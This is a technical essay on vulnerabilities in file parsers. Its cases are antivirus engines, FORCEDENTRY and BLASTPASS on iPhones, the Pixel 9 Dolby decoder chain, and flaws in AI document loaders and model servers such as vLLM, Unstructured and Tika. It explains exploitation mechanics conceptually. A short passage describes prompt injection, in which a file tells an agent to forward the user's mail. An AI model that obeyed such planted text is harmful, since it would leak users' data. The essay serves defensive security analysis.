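In May 2017, Ormandy and his colleague Natalie Silvanovich found CVE-2017-0290 in the engine that Microsoft's scanners share. Microsoft (2017) listed Windows Defender on Windows 7, 8.1 and 10 among the affected products, along with Security Essentials, several business scanners, and the mail server Exchange.

The flaw was in the JavaScript interpreter, which evaluated anything that looked like a script to determine whether it was malicious. One function did not check that its input was text, so if a script supplied a number instead, the engine could treat that number as a memory address. NVD classifies the error as type confusion. The engine ran as SYSTEM without a sandbox, so an attacker who exploited the flaw could install programs, read or delete data, and create new accounts. CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability*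 (2017) noted that the victim did not have to read the email that carried the file.

Microsoft fixed this flaw much faster than Symantec had fixed its own. According to CERT-EU, the researchers discovered it on a Saturday, and Microsoft released the fix the following Monday, 8 May. Engine updates arrive with virus definitions, so most computers would receive the fix automatically within 48 hours. Microsoft knew of no attacks at the time and rated exploitation as "less likely". The Project Zero report placed flaws in this service among the most severe possible in Windows, because of the service's privileges and because almost every Windows computer ran it.

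More flaws followed within weeks. Mimoso (2017), in *Another RCE Vulnerability Patched in Microsoft Malware Protection Engine*, reported one in the engine's emulator for Windows programs. Ormandy disclosed it to Microsoft on 7 June, and the company fixed it later that month. Attackers seem to have eventually used at least one flaw in the engine. According to the vulnerability index Vulners, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added CVE-2017-8540, another flaw from May 2017, to its catalogue of exploited flaws in March 2022.

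### The Defender sandbox

Fixing individual flaws still left an engine that ran dozens of parsers as SYSTEM. *Microsoft didn’t sandbox Windows Defender, so I did* (August 2017), from the security company Trail of Bits, presents an alternative: a prototype that runs the engine in an AppContainer, a Windows sandbox in which a program has only the permissions it has explicitly been given. The underlying framework could also run a sandboxed program on a different computer. A prototype is still far from a product that has to check files on a busy machine without slowing it down.

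Microsoft announced its own sandbox on 26 October 2018, explaining that its engineers had split the scanner into two processes. One keeps full privileges for the work that needs them. The other, which has low privileges and also runs in an AppContainer, does the riskiest work, such as scanning untrusted input and unpacking archives. An attacker who takes over a parser should then control only the low-privilege process.

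Every exchange between the sandboxed process and the scanner's other process takes time, and other programs may have to wait for the scanner before they can use a file. The engineers kept these exchanges few and scheduled them for when the delay mattered least, such as while the computer was already reading from disk. The sandboxed process requests only the parts of a file that it needs, which avoids copying the whole file. Direct access to open files would have been faster, but in many situations it would have given the sandboxed process significant privileges. Both processes need the virus definitions, so they share one copy in memory that neither can change while running.

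The processes also must not wait for each other forever, and the sandboxed process's own activity must not trigger new scans.

**Acting on infected files.** A scanner may also try to disinfect a program by rewriting it to restore its original state. If the sandboxed process could do this, an attacker who controlled that process could rewrite programs too, so Microsoft left disinfection to the privileged process. The privileged process presumably still has to rely on some of the sandboxed process's output, so attackers still have reason to target the connection between them.

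The sandbox was optional at first because Microsoft wanted to introduce it gradually across a wide range of hardware and software. Its engineers wrote the scanning code so that it could run in either process, and Windows could select which one at runtime. Microsoft first enabled the sandbox for some participants in its Windows testing programme. Everyone else could turn it on by changing a system setting and restarting. In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation still gave these manual instructions and did not list any version of Windows that enables the sandbox by default. With the sandbox off, the privileged process scans the files, as it did in 2017.

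### Scanner flaws since then

ClamAV, an open-source scanner that many mail servers use, fixed 25 flaws with CVE numbers in three rounds of updates between July and November 2026. ClamAV (2026) describes one of them, CVE-2026-20213, as an integer overflow, a calculation whose result is too large for the space that holds it. A malformed program packed with ASPack could trigger it and make the scanner write past the end of its memory. The flaw dated from 2007, nine years before Ormandy published the Symantec findings about the same packer. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-20213* lists a scanner crash as the consequence, which is much less serious than control of a kernel. On a mail server, however, a crash may delay messages or let them through unscanned, depending on the configuration.

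Bundled libraries also remain a problem. In August, ClamAV adopted a fix for a flaw in its copy of UnRAR, the library it uses to unpack RAR archives. The flaw has a CVE number from 2025.

AI models now find some of these old flaws. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-Z477W54M · cisco-talos/clamav* (2026) documents a flaw dating from 2004 in another ClamAV unpacker, which its model Claude Mythos Preview found by analysing the code without running it. Trail of Bits confirmed the finding and sent it to ClamAV's developers on 9 April 2026. A patch followed on 7 May, and the updates of 1 July included it. Repairs often lag far behind discoveries. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight, though some disclosures may have been recent.

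A 2025 flaw in ImunifyAV, a scanner for web servers, allowed a crafted file to make the scanner run an attacker's commands without corrupting memory. Attackers often scramble malicious scripts to hide what they do, and the scanner reverses the scrambling before inspecting them. According to Imunify360 (2025), the code for this step took function names from the scanned file and called those functions without checking whether they were safe. The attacker's commands could run with privileges up to root. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-65530* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10. The developers released a fix on 23 October 2025 that limits the scanner to a list of safe functions, and they knew of no attacks.

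### Comparing scanners with agents

Like antivirus engines, agents open many file formats, but their developers can drop formats that antivirus companies had to support. If a scanner drops support for an old archive format, malware can hide in that format. An agent that handles invoices can refuse such an archive with almost no loss of usefulness, and its developer can remove the parser. Agents with access to a command shell are harder to limit, because they may look for another tool, or install one, when the document loader fails.

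Like antivirus scanners, AI agents open files automatically, but only those their tasks involve, while a scanner inspects nearly everything that reaches the disk. This difference matters little to an attacker when an agent processes every incoming email, because the attacker can reach either program by sending a message.

Agents have different privileges from antivirus engines. An agent rarely runs in the kernel or as SYSTEM, so a flaw in one of its parsers usually gives an attacker less control over the machine. However, its access tokens may let the attacker into mailboxes and cloud storage on other companies' servers. In both cases, the danger comes from combining untrusted input, unsafe code and high privilege, which a later rule from browser development forbids.

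Agents may be harder to patch than antivirus engines. Microsoft could fix its engine on most computers within two days because scanners already received daily updates. A document loader has no update channel of its own, so the developer of each agent has to notice that a library has a flaw and install the new version. Symantec, a security company, had failed to do this for seven years. The operator of a hosted agent can at least update it for all users at once.

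The comparison between scanners and agents is weakest when a file contains instructions. A scanner compares text with known patterns or analyses it by fixed rules, so a sentence asking it to forward the user's mail has no effect, but an agent may act on that sentence. Scanners do sometimes carry out instructions in a file by mistake, as ImunifyAV did when it called the functions a file named. ClamAV's November updates fixed a related error, in which the scanner's logging code could treat text from an attacker as formatting commands. Programmers could fix both flaws completely, by limiting the functions ImunifyAV may call and by making ClamAV pass the text strictly as data, but prompt injection has no comparably complete fix.

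This difference also affects what a sandbox can achieve. A sandboxed scanner can return a short result in a fixed format, such as the name of the malware it found, and the privileged process can check that result before acting on it. An agent usually needs the document's full text, which may contain hidden instructions.

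## The 2021 iMessage attack that computed inside an image decoder

In 2020, two years after Microsoft announced its sandbox for Defender, Apple added one called BlastDoor to iMessage to contain risky parsing. But by February 2021, attackers were infecting iPhones through iMessage by sending a file that the phone decoded outside BlastDoor. The spyware they installed came from NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells hacking tools to governments.

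### The files on an activist's phone

Citizen Lab examined a Saudi activist's phone in March 2021 and found Pegasus, NSO's spyware, according to its report *FORCEDENTRY NSO Group iMessage Zero-Click Exploit Captured in the Wild* (2021). When it later re-examined a backup of the phone, it found 31 files with names ending in ".gif" that had arrived just before the infection. Twenty-seven were actually copies of one 748-byte Photoshop file, and each copy had crashed the process that handled it. The other four were PDFs that contained data in JBIG2, a compression format for scanned pages.

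The files matched two types of crash that Citizen Lab had seen on another hacked phone. Citizen Lab sent the files to Apple on 7 September, and on 13 September Apple confirmed the attack and released a fix for the flaw, CVE-2021-30860. Citizen Lab named the exploit FORCEDENTRY.

Citizen Lab attributed the attack to NSO with high confidence, for two reasons. The spyware incompletely deleted its traces from a database on the phone, in a way the group had seen only with Pegasus. It also used a process name that had appeared in a 2020 Pegasus attack on an Al Jazeera journalist. Citizen Lab had never published that name, so an imitator could not have copied it from the group's reports.

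In 2016, NSO's targets received text messages with links and had to tap one. FORCEDENTRY needed only the target's phone number or Apple ID.

### Why the phone opened a PDF

Beer and Groß (2021), both at Google's Project Zero, analysed a sample that Citizen Lab had shared with them. They found that the attack got in through the code that made animated GIFs repeat endlessly in iMessage. A GIF file contains a number that sets how many times it repeats, so iMessage made an altered copy of any GIF soon after the message arrived and well before the user saw it. Apple's developers probably meant to copy the file and change only that number, but the function they called decoded the whole picture and wrote a new GIF from the result.

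iMessage sent a file to this function if its name ended in ".gif". The function then used ImageIO, which ignores the name and picks a decoder based on the content. A PDF with the right name therefore passed the first test as a GIF and went to the PDF parser after the second. More than 20 image formats became reachable without any action by the victim, along with probably hundreds of thousands of lines of code, for a feature that needed one format. iMessage could have closed this route by rejecting every file whose content was not a GIF.

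### JBIG2 and the overflow

JBIG2 dates from the late 1990s, when storage and bandwidth were scarce, and handles only black and white pixels. A scanned page of English contains hundreds of nearly identical letters "e". The encoder stores one of them with a list of positions, and the decoder draws that shape at each position. A poor encoder may merge different characters that look similar, which has put wrong figures in scanned invoices. This is one reason the format is now uncommon.

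The format can also store corrections, which the decoder combines pixel by pixel with the shape it has already drawn, using the logical operations AND, OR, XOR and XNOR. Each pixel in a black-and-white image is a single bit, so XOR with a 1 flips the pixel and XOR with a 0 leaves it unchanged.

Apple had taken its JBIG2 code from Xpdf, an open-source PDF viewer. The code used a 32-bit counter to add up the shapes in several parts of the file. Such a counter restarts at zero after 4,294,967,295, so it would store a total of 4,294,967,300 as 4. The decoder reserved memory based on the stored total, then began copying in an entry for every shape, which took more space than it had reserved.

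The overflow corrupted the decoder's record of the page's size. After that, drawing commands could read and change memory far outside the page.

### A computer made of drawing commands

An attacker who can change memory still has to find the right location, because the operating system varies where it loads code and data. In a web browser, the attacker can use JavaScript to find it. JBIG2 has no scripting language, and the decoder goes through the file's commands once, in order.

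NSO's developers did the calculations with the correction operations. Applied to single bits, these operations are logic gates, the building blocks of processors. Two of them, XOR and AND, can add a pair of one-digit binary numbers. For 1 + 1, XOR gives the digit 0 and AND gives the carry 1, making 10, which is two in binary. With enough gates, a circuit can compute any function that a computer can.

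Beer and Groß reported that the attack used more than 70,000 drawing commands to build a small computer, with registers to hold intermediate values and circuits to add and compare 64-bit numbers. The attack used this computer to search memory, do arithmetic and prepare the next stage. Beer and Groß called FORCEDENTRY one of the most technically sophisticated exploits they had ever seen.

The case has become the standard illustration of a weird machine because the parts are unusually easy to tell apart. The overflow put the decoder into an unplanned state, and the drawing commands, which otherwise could only have changed pixels on a page, then served as the instructions. The decoder carried out each command much as its programmers had written it, but on memory unrelated to the picture.

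A file format can be unsafe even if it doesn't support scripts. Blocking JavaScript in PDFs removes an easy way for attackers to run computations, but this attack used no JavaScript.

### BlastDoor, and the route around it

Before iOS 14, a process called imagent parsed incoming messages. Groß reverse engineered the new design and found that imagent now hands each message to BlastDoor almost immediately. BlastDoor decompresses the message, extracts its fields, checks that each has the right type, and returns the result as a structured object. It also processes the data iMessage uses to build link previews. Apple wrote most of BlastDoor in Swift, a largely memory-safe language, but kept some older parsers in C and Objective-C, including the one for XML.

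The sandbox prevented BlastDoor from opening network connections or communicating with hardware drivers, and it allowed access to almost no files and only a handful of other services. According to a comment in Apple's configuration, the aim was to make the process "as close to compute-only as possible".

Apple also made repeated attempts slower. Attackers could previously locate the system's libraries in memory by sending about 20 messages and observing which ones crashed the receiving process. iOS 14 moved the libraries after such a crash and doubled the wait before each restart, up to about 20 minutes.

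These changes seem to have worked for a while. Citizen Lab suspected that BlastDoor had stopped KISMET, an earlier NSO exploit for iMessage, and that NSO developed FORCEDENTRY in response. The GIF feature ran in a different process, IMTranscoderAgent, so the attackers did not have to break out of BlastDoor.

IMTranscoderAgent ran in its own, looser sandbox. In a second analysis, Beer and Groß (2022) described how the attack escaped this sandbox by sending data to a more privileged process that handles mobile telephony. That process marked part of the data as safe without checking it, then evaluated it as a small program. Because this step did not corrupt memory, defences against memory corruption did not stop it. The researchers were struck by how much other code an attacker could reach from a sandbox that should have been fairly restrictive.

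Apple fixed more than the counter. iOS 15.0, released a week after the first fix, removed the GIF feature from IMTranscoderAgent and moved all GIF decoding into BlastDoor. Phones that stayed on iOS 14 received version 14.8.1 in October, which restricted the image formats that IMTranscoderAgent could open. iOS 15.1 also limited what the evaluated expressions could do.

A sandbox protects only against malicious files that are parsed inside it. Developers can easily make the same mistake with an AI agent. They may run the document loader in a container but let the mail library, the type detection or a thumbnail generator parse the same attachment in the process that holds the access tokens. Before relying on the container, they have to find all the code that reads the file, including code for minor features.

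### BLASTPASS, an attack inside the sandbox

Attackers used a renamed file again in the BLASTPASS attack of 2023. They sent a pass for Apple's Wallet app containing an image named as a PNG that was really a WebP, a newer format. Beer found that BlastDoor decoded the image in the samples and that the attackers' code ran inside BlastDoor, although many researchers had assumed that this attack also bypassed it.

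The WebP library built a decoding table from the file before checking whether the table's data was valid. The check caught the bad data and the decoder stopped, but it had already written outside its memory. LangSec researchers warn against processing input before validating it in this way. The attackers did not need a weird machine this time because they already knew where the phone's code was in memory, probably from a separate flaw.

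Once running, the attackers' code waited for another iMessage containing the key to decrypt the next stage. Beer could not recover that message but thought the next stage was very likely an escape from BlastDoor. By then, BlastDoor's sandbox rules allowed access to some graphics drivers, though Groß had found in early 2021 that they blocked all drivers. Apple may have loosened the rules because image decoding needs those drivers. If so, moving the decoders into the sandbox weakened it somewhat.

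Crash logs that Beer received in late 2024 strongly indicated that the WebP flaw had also been reachable outside BlastDoor, in the Messages app. Beer concluded that isolating processes makes an attack longer but doesn't necessarily reduce how much code a stranger can reach at the start.

### CVE-2025-43300

Quarkslab analysed CVE-2025-43300, a flaw in Apple's code for DNG photographs. Apple was aware of a report that someone may have used it in an "extremely sophisticated attack" on specific people, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-43300* (2025). CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 21 August 2025. Within days, outside researchers had compared the old and new versions of the software and reproduced a crash in the code that decompresses lossless JPEG data.

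A crash confirms the flaw but falls well short of the control over a phone that a spyware operator needs. Apple's description of the flaw does not identify the victims or explain how the image reached them. Social media posts that Intruder collected connect the attack to a WhatsApp flaw, CVE-2025-55177. One post, from May 2026, relayed a security company's report that attackers had taken over WhatsApp accounts on phones running iOS 16 without any click by the victims, then asked the victims' contacts for money. If this is correct, ordinary fraudsters are now using an attack once reserved for a few targets. Apple had issued fixes for phones that cannot run versions later than iOS 15 or 16, so the remaining victims would be people who had not installed them.

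### CVE-2026-86950

The CoreGraphics flaw that Apple fixed on 28 September 2026 is in the same framework as the FORCEDENTRY flaw. Intruder's *CVE-2026-86950* (2026) reports that Apple said the known attacks targeted versions before iOS 27, and that CISA gave federal agencies until 2 October to install the fix. The agencies had three weeks for the 2025 flaw.

Most of the public technical detail comes from a 30 September analysis by the security company Calif, covered in The Hacker News' *Apple CoreGraphics PoC Emerges as WhatsApp PDF Checks Hint at Possible Delivery* (2026). Calif compared iOS 26.7 with 26.7.1 and found that Apple had changed only one library, adding the same fix in more than 20 places across eight drawing functions.

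These functions convert the coordinates of a letter's outline from one number format to another. When a coordinate was too large for the new format, one function replaced it with the largest value allowed, and another cut off the digits that did not fit. Because the two functions could produce different values from the same coordinate, much as two separate parsers can from the same file, CoreGraphics could calculate too narrow a box for the letter, reserve too little memory, and write outside that memory.

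Calif triggered the flaw with a PDF containing a specially made font, using the same path an app uses to preview an attachment. It published a full record of the crash on a Mac and reported the same result on an iPhone, but published no separate record for the iPhone. It did not demonstrate code execution or obtain the file the attackers used.

The delivery route is also uncertain. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had reported the flaw to Apple, so Calif compared two recent versions of WhatsApp. The newer one had extra code in its attachment scanner to look for suspicious fonts in PDFs and stop WhatsApp from parsing such files automatically. Calif treated this as circumstantial evidence that the attackers had used WhatsApp. The first version of Calif's analysis went further, suggesting that WhatsApp could deliver a harmful PDF when the victim opened a chat from a trusted contact with automatic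 downloads switched on. The Hacker News noted that this sentence had since been removed and that the published analysis did not test delivery through WhatsApp.

Apple's September fix did not cover iPhones and iPads too old to run iOS 26. *Apple Backports CoreGraphics Zero-Day Fix to Older iPhones* (Reyes, 2026) reports that these devices received it about a month later. By then, Calif's analysis of the flaw had been public for almost four weeks.

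## Automatic transcription and the Pixel 9 audio decoder

In the FORCEDENTRY attack, a feature for looping GIFs exposed the parsers for more than 20 image formats to files from strangers. Speech recognition on Android phones similarly exposed audio decoders. Google Messages, the texting app on many of these phones, transcribes audio messages as they arrive. The speech recognition model takes sound samples as input, not compressed files, so the phone decodes each message before the user touches it.

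In January 2026, Google Project Zero described how an attacker could exploit automatic transcription. The Dolby Unified Decoder (UDC), which handles film and television sound formats, was one of the decoders a message could reach. The researchers found a memory corruption flaw in it, CVE-2025-54957, and combined it with one other flaw to take over a Pixel 9 without any action by the phone's owner. The case shows how an AI feature can enlarge a zero-click attack surface.

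### How a film decoder became reachable

Google Messages could use every decoder on the phone for its transcripts. On the Pixel 9, a second process also decoded incoming audio, apparently to make messages searchable, though the researchers were not sure. Most Android manufacturers include the UDC so that their phones can play films. Android phones have no encoder for its formats, so people are very unlikely to send each other messages in them, and transcribing such messages was of almost no benefit to users.

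Attackers could already reach an earlier flaw on Samsung phones by the same route. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero found CVE-2024-49415 in Samsung's decoder for Monkey's Audio, an uncommon music format. The decoder's block of memory had room for one byte per sample, but 24-bit audio takes three, so the decoder could write up to three times as much as would fit. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker could reach it through the transcription service if the phone used RCS, a successor to SMS that is on by default on the Galaxy S23 and S24. Samsung fixed the flaw in December 2024. The following month, Silvanovich said that local transcription had made flaws in audio decoders "fully-remote", as quoted by Security Affairs. Five months later, attackers could still reach the Dolby decoder in the same way.

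### The flaw, and the work it took

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54957* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to an integer overflow, the same kind of error as in Apple's JBIG2 decoder. The UDC can miscalculate how much memory it needs for certain extra data in the audio stream and reserve too little. The same miscalculation makes the code's bounds check ineffective.

Dolby (2025) pointed out that its authoring tools can't produce a file that triggers the flaw, but attackers can create one without those tools. Dolby described such a file as manually edited but "valid", while INCIBE calls it malformed, so it is unclear whether a recogniser would have rejected it.

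Ivan Fratric, also of Project Zero, found the flaw in less than two days, during a week the team had set aside for the decoder. The team had already spent about three weeks studying how data enters the decoder and setting up tools. It estimated that exploiting the flaw took another eight person-weeks. The other flaw was in the driver for BigWave, a video component in the phone's processor. The driver, which lets the operating system control that component, ran in the kernel. A researcher found this flaw in less than a day, after about four weeks of work on an analysis tool, and needed three weeks for a basic demonstration.

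These figures leave out some of the work, because the team had already reviewed other audio decoders with mixed results. Its members are also unusually skilled. But companies that sell spyware employ skilled people too, and much of the preparation can be reused. Google Project Zero concluded that a well-resourced attacker could almost certainly find the flaws for such an attack in a matter of person-weeks.

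Android's developers had invested in testing media decoders, partly through fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to find crashes. As far as the researchers knew, Pixel's fuzzing did not cover the UDC. They doubted that fuzzing would have found this flaw, but the gap suggests that the decoder had received less attention than its exposure to attack warranted.

### Six months to a fix

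| Date | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2025 | The researchers report the flaw to Dolby | 0 |
| 18 September 2025 | Google sends the first fixes to ChromeOS, its laptop system | 84 |
| 8 October 2025 | The Pixel team receives Dolby's fix | 104 |
| 15 October 2025 | The researchers publish the flaw | 111 |
| 12 November 2025 | Samsung becomes the first phone maker to fix it | 139 |
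| 5 January 2026 | Google fixes it on Pixel phones | 193 |

Pixel owners thus waited 54 days longer than Samsung owners, and for 82 days their phones had a flaw that anyone could read about.

Sources disagree about the last date. Android's *Pixel Update Bulletin* (2025), dated 2 December, already lists both flaws among its fixes, and SecurityWeek also reports a December patch for the Dolby flaw. If they are right, the Dolby flaw was public for 48 days before the fix. However, Google Project Zero (2026) stated in May that the Dolby exploit still worked on phones with the December patch level, which supports the January date.

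Some of the delay came from how the decoder reaches phones. Google can update certain Android libraries directly through the Play Store, but the UDC is Dolby's product and does not ship as part of Android. Each manufacturer therefore has to obtain the fix, build it into a system update and often wait for mobile carriers to approve it. Some manufacturers deliver such updates late or not at all.

### Moderate or Critical

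The researchers also blamed Dolby's security advisory for the delay. Dolby rated the flaw Medium, with a score of 6.7 out of 10. The company said the risk on Pixel phones might be higher if an attacker combined the flaw with other known ones. For devices other than Android phones, it considered the risk of malicious use low and wrote that "the most commonly observed outcome is a media player crash or restart".

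Google Project Zero replied that a crash is the most common outcome of even the worst memory corruption flaws, which is why most security teams rate a flaw by the greatest access it could give an attacker. Symantec had used similar wording about crashes in 2016. The Dolby flaw alone let an attacker run code in the decoder's process. The attacker needed another flaw only to reach the rest of the phone, as in almost every modern attack. The researchers agreed that the danger depends on the device, since a smart TV may play sound only from a few trusted streaming services. They thought Dolby should have told manufacturers exactly what the flaw allowed and let them judge the risk to their own products.

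Android rated the flaw Moderate, following a published table. An archived version of Android's *Security updates and resources* bases the rating on where an attacker's code would run and whether the attacker needs prior access to the phone:

| Where the attacker's code runs | Remote attack | Attack from the phone itself |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed process with minimal permissions | Moderate | Low |
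| Ordinary app | High | Moderate |
| Privileged process or kernel | Critical | High |

The Dolby decoder ran in a sandboxed process, so its flaw was rated Moderate. The BigWave flaw let code running on the phone take control of the kernel. The severity table rates this High, but Android lowered it to Moderate under a rule for attacks that already require a privileged position. The researchers questioned the lower rating because the decoder's sandboxed process could reach the BigWave driver. Together, the two Moderate flaws let a remote attacker control the kernel, which the table rates Critical.

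A lower rating for flaws inside a sandbox makes sense if the sandbox stops attacks from spreading beyond it. Some companies prioritize the code that strangers can reach and others prioritize the sandbox. Google Project Zero saw advantages in both approaches, but Android had at first prioritized neither. The researchers called this a diffusion of responsibility, in which decoder makers expect the platform to contain the damage, while the platform's developers rely too heavily on their suppliers' code being free of bugs.

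Samsung rated the Dolby flaw Critical. Android later told the researchers that it had changed its rating table and would rate future flaws of this type Critical as well. Android (2026) rated the Dolby flaw Critical in its 5 January bulletin and attributed the assessment to Dolby, whose own October advisory had rated it Medium. Public databases also disagreed. Croatia's computer emergency team, CERT.hr, scores the flaw 6.5 in *CVE-2025-54957*, while INCIBE scores it 9.8.

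Ratings since then have been mixed. In line with the new policy, Android (2026) gave a Critical rating in March to CVE-2026-0006, a remote code execution flaw in its media decoders. It also listed the flaw among those Google could fix through the Play Store.

In December 2026, Google fixed CVE-2026-59024, an out-of-bounds write in Android's decoder for MPEG-2, a video format used on DVDs. The flaw could let a remote attacker run code without any action by the user, according to The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026). Google rated it only High, although CISA scored it 9.8. Google had no reports of attacks. It did not explain how an attacker would reach the decoder, so it is unclear whether an automatic feature had exposed it or why the rating was lower than in March.

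### Bounds checks and a missing filter

Apple's devices also contain the UDC. The researchers crashed it on a MacBook Air and an iPhone 17 Pro, according to SecurityWeek, but by January 2026 they had not exploited it on either type of device. Apple had compiled the decoder with an option called -fbounds-safety, which adds checks that memory accesses stay within bounds. If a check fails, the program stops, so an attack that could have taken over the process only crashes it.

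The added check worked even though the decoder's own check had failed, and Apple did not need to know about the flaw in advance. Such checks slow a program somewhat. Google Project Zero suggested that Dolby consider providing this kind of protection on every platform.

Processors can also help through memory tagging, in which the processor labels blocks of memory and stops a program that uses the wrong label. Pixel phones have had this feature since the Pixel 8, but Google enables it only for people who opt into a protection mode. Apple's newer version would not have stopped the Dolby flaw without the compiler's checks, because the decoder manages its own memory, but it would make a kernel flaw like the one in BigWave harder to exploit.

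The Pixel 9 also lacked a seccomp filter for the decoder's process. A program uses system calls to have the kernel open files, reserve memory or communicate with hardware, and seccomp can block the calls it doesn't need. An attacker who controls the program then has fewer ways to attack the kernel. Android's open-source code includes such a filter for the decoder's process, and several other Android 16 devices that the researchers tested had it in place.

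The researchers estimated that the filter would have added at least a person-month to their work, so it would have slowed attackers but probably not stopped a determined one. Its absence was easy to miss because the decoder worked normally without it. The researchers recommended testing such protections regularly, ideally for every release. Agent developers can do the same by running a harmless program in the document loader's sandbox and confirming that forbidden system calls fail.

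### The Pixel 10

Google Project Zero reported in May 2026 that adapting the Dolby exploit to the Pixel 10 was fairly straightforward. The newer phone doesn't have BigWave, but the researchers found another serious flaw in the driver for its video hardware. The same developers maintained both drivers, and a cursory audit was enough to find the new flaw. The researchers had hoped that their BigWave report, five months earlier, would prompt those developers to check their other drivers.

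Android handled the new flaw better, however, rating it High from the start and fixing it in 71 days. The researcher who reported it had never before seen an Android driver flaw fixed within 90 days of a report.

Like BlastDoor on iPhones, Android's sandbox for media decoders allows access to some hardware drivers. Google's threat intelligence group has reported 16 Android driver flaws that attackers exploited between 2023 and January 2026.

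### Fewer formats

Better ratings, compiler checks and filters all require work from several companies, and the phone remains exposed until they finish. Google could have closed this route by leaving the UDC out of automatic transcription, which would also have blocked zero-click attacks through any other flaw in the decoder, including undiscovered ones. Google Project Zero recommended excluding the UDC and other rarely used decoders in this way. Films would still play when the user opened them, but an attacker would have to persuade someone to open one.

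An agent that transcribes voice messages should likewise automatically process only the few formats that users send. FFmpeg supports hundreds of formats, but a developer can build it with only the decoders for, say, AAC, Opus and MP3. These decoders may still have flaws, so they need prompt updates. The agent also has to check a file's content, not just its name, to enforce the format limit. If a user needs a rare format, the agent can ask before opening the file and decode it in a stricter sandbox.

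## Flaws in the software that prepares files for AI models

A phone has to decode a voice message before its speech recognition model can transcribe it. Larger AI systems similarly prepare documents, images and video, using document loaders, image libraries and the server programs that run the models. Most of these contain or call older parsers. Four flaws published between December 2025 and October 2026 show different ways this software can fail. They were in vLLM, which serves models, the document loaders Unstructured and Apache Tika, and the image library Pillow.

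### vLLM and the decoder inside its video library

vLLM is an open-source program that runs a language model on a server and answers requests from other software. Some of the models it serves accept images and video as well as text, and a request can contain a link to a video instead of the video itself. vLLM downloads the file, has another library decode it into frames, and passes the frames to the model.

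That library is OpenCV, which is widely used for computer vision. According to Corgea's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing*, OpenCV includes its own copy of FFmpeg 5.1. FFmpeg contains a decoder for each compression method a video may use and selects one based on the file. One of these methods is JPEG 2000, a still-image format that digital cinemas use for film frames. Whoever makes the video can therefore choose this decoder, just as the sender of a picture chooses the decoder on an iPhone.

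Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* explains that the vLLM flaw depends on a heap overflow in the JPEG 2000 decoder, CVE-2025-9951. To do more than crash the server, an attacker also has to know where things are in memory.

vLLM revealed this in an error message. If a client sent an invalid image, Pillow reported an error, and vLLM returned the text of the error, which included a memory address, to the client. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* puts the effect at a drop from 4 billion guesses to about 8. Since 4 billion is roughly 2³² and 8 is 2³, the message gave away about 29 of 32 unknown bits. The developers of FORCEDENTRY had to build a computer from drawing commands to search memory for what they needed.

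Together, the leak and the overflow let an attacker run commands on the server. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), a default installation required no login, and even on servers that required a key, the attack could use a route that processed requests before checking the key. Only servers that offered a video model were affected. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and version 0.14.1 fixed it.

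Stricter login checks would not have protected every server. If an agent receives a video by email and forwards it to its own model server, the request comes from a legitimate client with a valid key, even though a stranger made the file.

### Why an operator may not know about the decoder

Companies usually use a scanner that checks the names and versions of installed packages against a database of known flaws. On a vLLM server, the list of Python packages includes OpenCV, but the FFmpeg inside it is compiled code and may have no entry of its own. A scanner can therefore easily miss a flaw listed under FFmpeg. The scanner may also find a second copy of FFmpeg that belongs to the operating system, but updating that copy doesn't fix the one in OpenCV.

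The separate CVE number for vLLM helps only vLLM's operators. A scanner searching for old versions of vLLM won't flag another program that uses the same video decoder through the same OpenCV package. Hacktron's libheif case follows the same pattern.

Fixes also have to reach every product that includes the software. Red Hat sells AI products that include vLLM. MITRE's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026), the official record of the flaw, lists eight separate Red Hat updates for four product versions. Red Hat found no workaround that met its standards, so its customers had to wait for these updates.

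### An attachment's name in Unstructured

Unstructured is software that extracts text from PDFs, emails, slides and other files and splits it into short passages. A company can store the passages in a database that an AI assistant searches when it answers questions. CVE-2025-64712 was a flaw in Unstructured's code for handling .msg files, the format Microsoft Outlook uses to save a single email with its attachments.

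The loader saved each attachment in a temporary folder before determining its type and extracting its text. Attias (2026) explains in *DESTRUCTURED* that the loader built the save location by joining the folder's name to the attachment's original name, which the sender had chosen. The loader did not remove the notation that file systems use for "the folder above this one", so a sender could choose a name that made it save the file outside the temporary folder. Programmers call this path traversal.

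The sender also controlled the attachment's content, so a stranger could create or overwrite any file the loader had permission to write. OSV's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026) scores the flaw 9.8 and describes only this ability to write files. Attias, a researcher at the security company Cyera, argues that this ability almost always lets an attacker run code, because servers run some files automatically, for example at startup. The damage depends on the loader's permissions. An attacker gains little if the loader runs in a container under a restricted account and can write only to its own temporary folder.

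The loader could have saved the temporary copy under a randomly generated name and kept the sender's filename only as a label.

Attias reported the flaw on 29 October 2025, and Unstructured fixed it in version 0.18.18, released nine days later. The company withheld the CVE details until 3 February 2026 because large customers who run the software on their own machines had not finished updating. It published them two days after Attias announced a plan to publish.

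The delay gave those customers time, but it left users of the free library without a warning for 88 days. Their scanners had no published warning to match against, and they had no particular reason to install a minor update. Attackers needed the announcement less, because the library is open source and anyone could look for the flaw by comparing the old code with the new.

### Outside resources in Apache Tika

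Apache Tika does a similar job in Java. ThaiCERT's *Critical XML External Entity (XXE) Vulnerability Found in Apache Tika* (2025), an alert from Thailand's national computer emergency team, describes Tika as widely used to extract content and heavily integrated into search indexing. Developers also use it to supply text to language models.

The flaw CVE-2025-66516 involved PDF forms in the XFA format, which is based on XML, a text format that labels data with tags. An XML document can define entities, abbreviations that the parser replaces with longer text. The text of an external entity is stored elsewhere, in a file on the same computer or at a web address. External entities are useful for assembling a long document from several files, but on a server, a stranger's document can use them to make the parser read local files or send requests over the network.

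Security researchers call this XML external entity injection, or XXE. The parser may copy a confidential file into the extracted text, or contact an internal server that the attacker can't reach from outside. ThaiCERT warned that attackers could access sensitive internal data. An agent passes the extracted text to the model, which might repeat parts of the confidential file in a summary or a reply to the sender.

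External entities are part of the XML standard, and developers normally prevent XXE by turning them off for untrusted documents.

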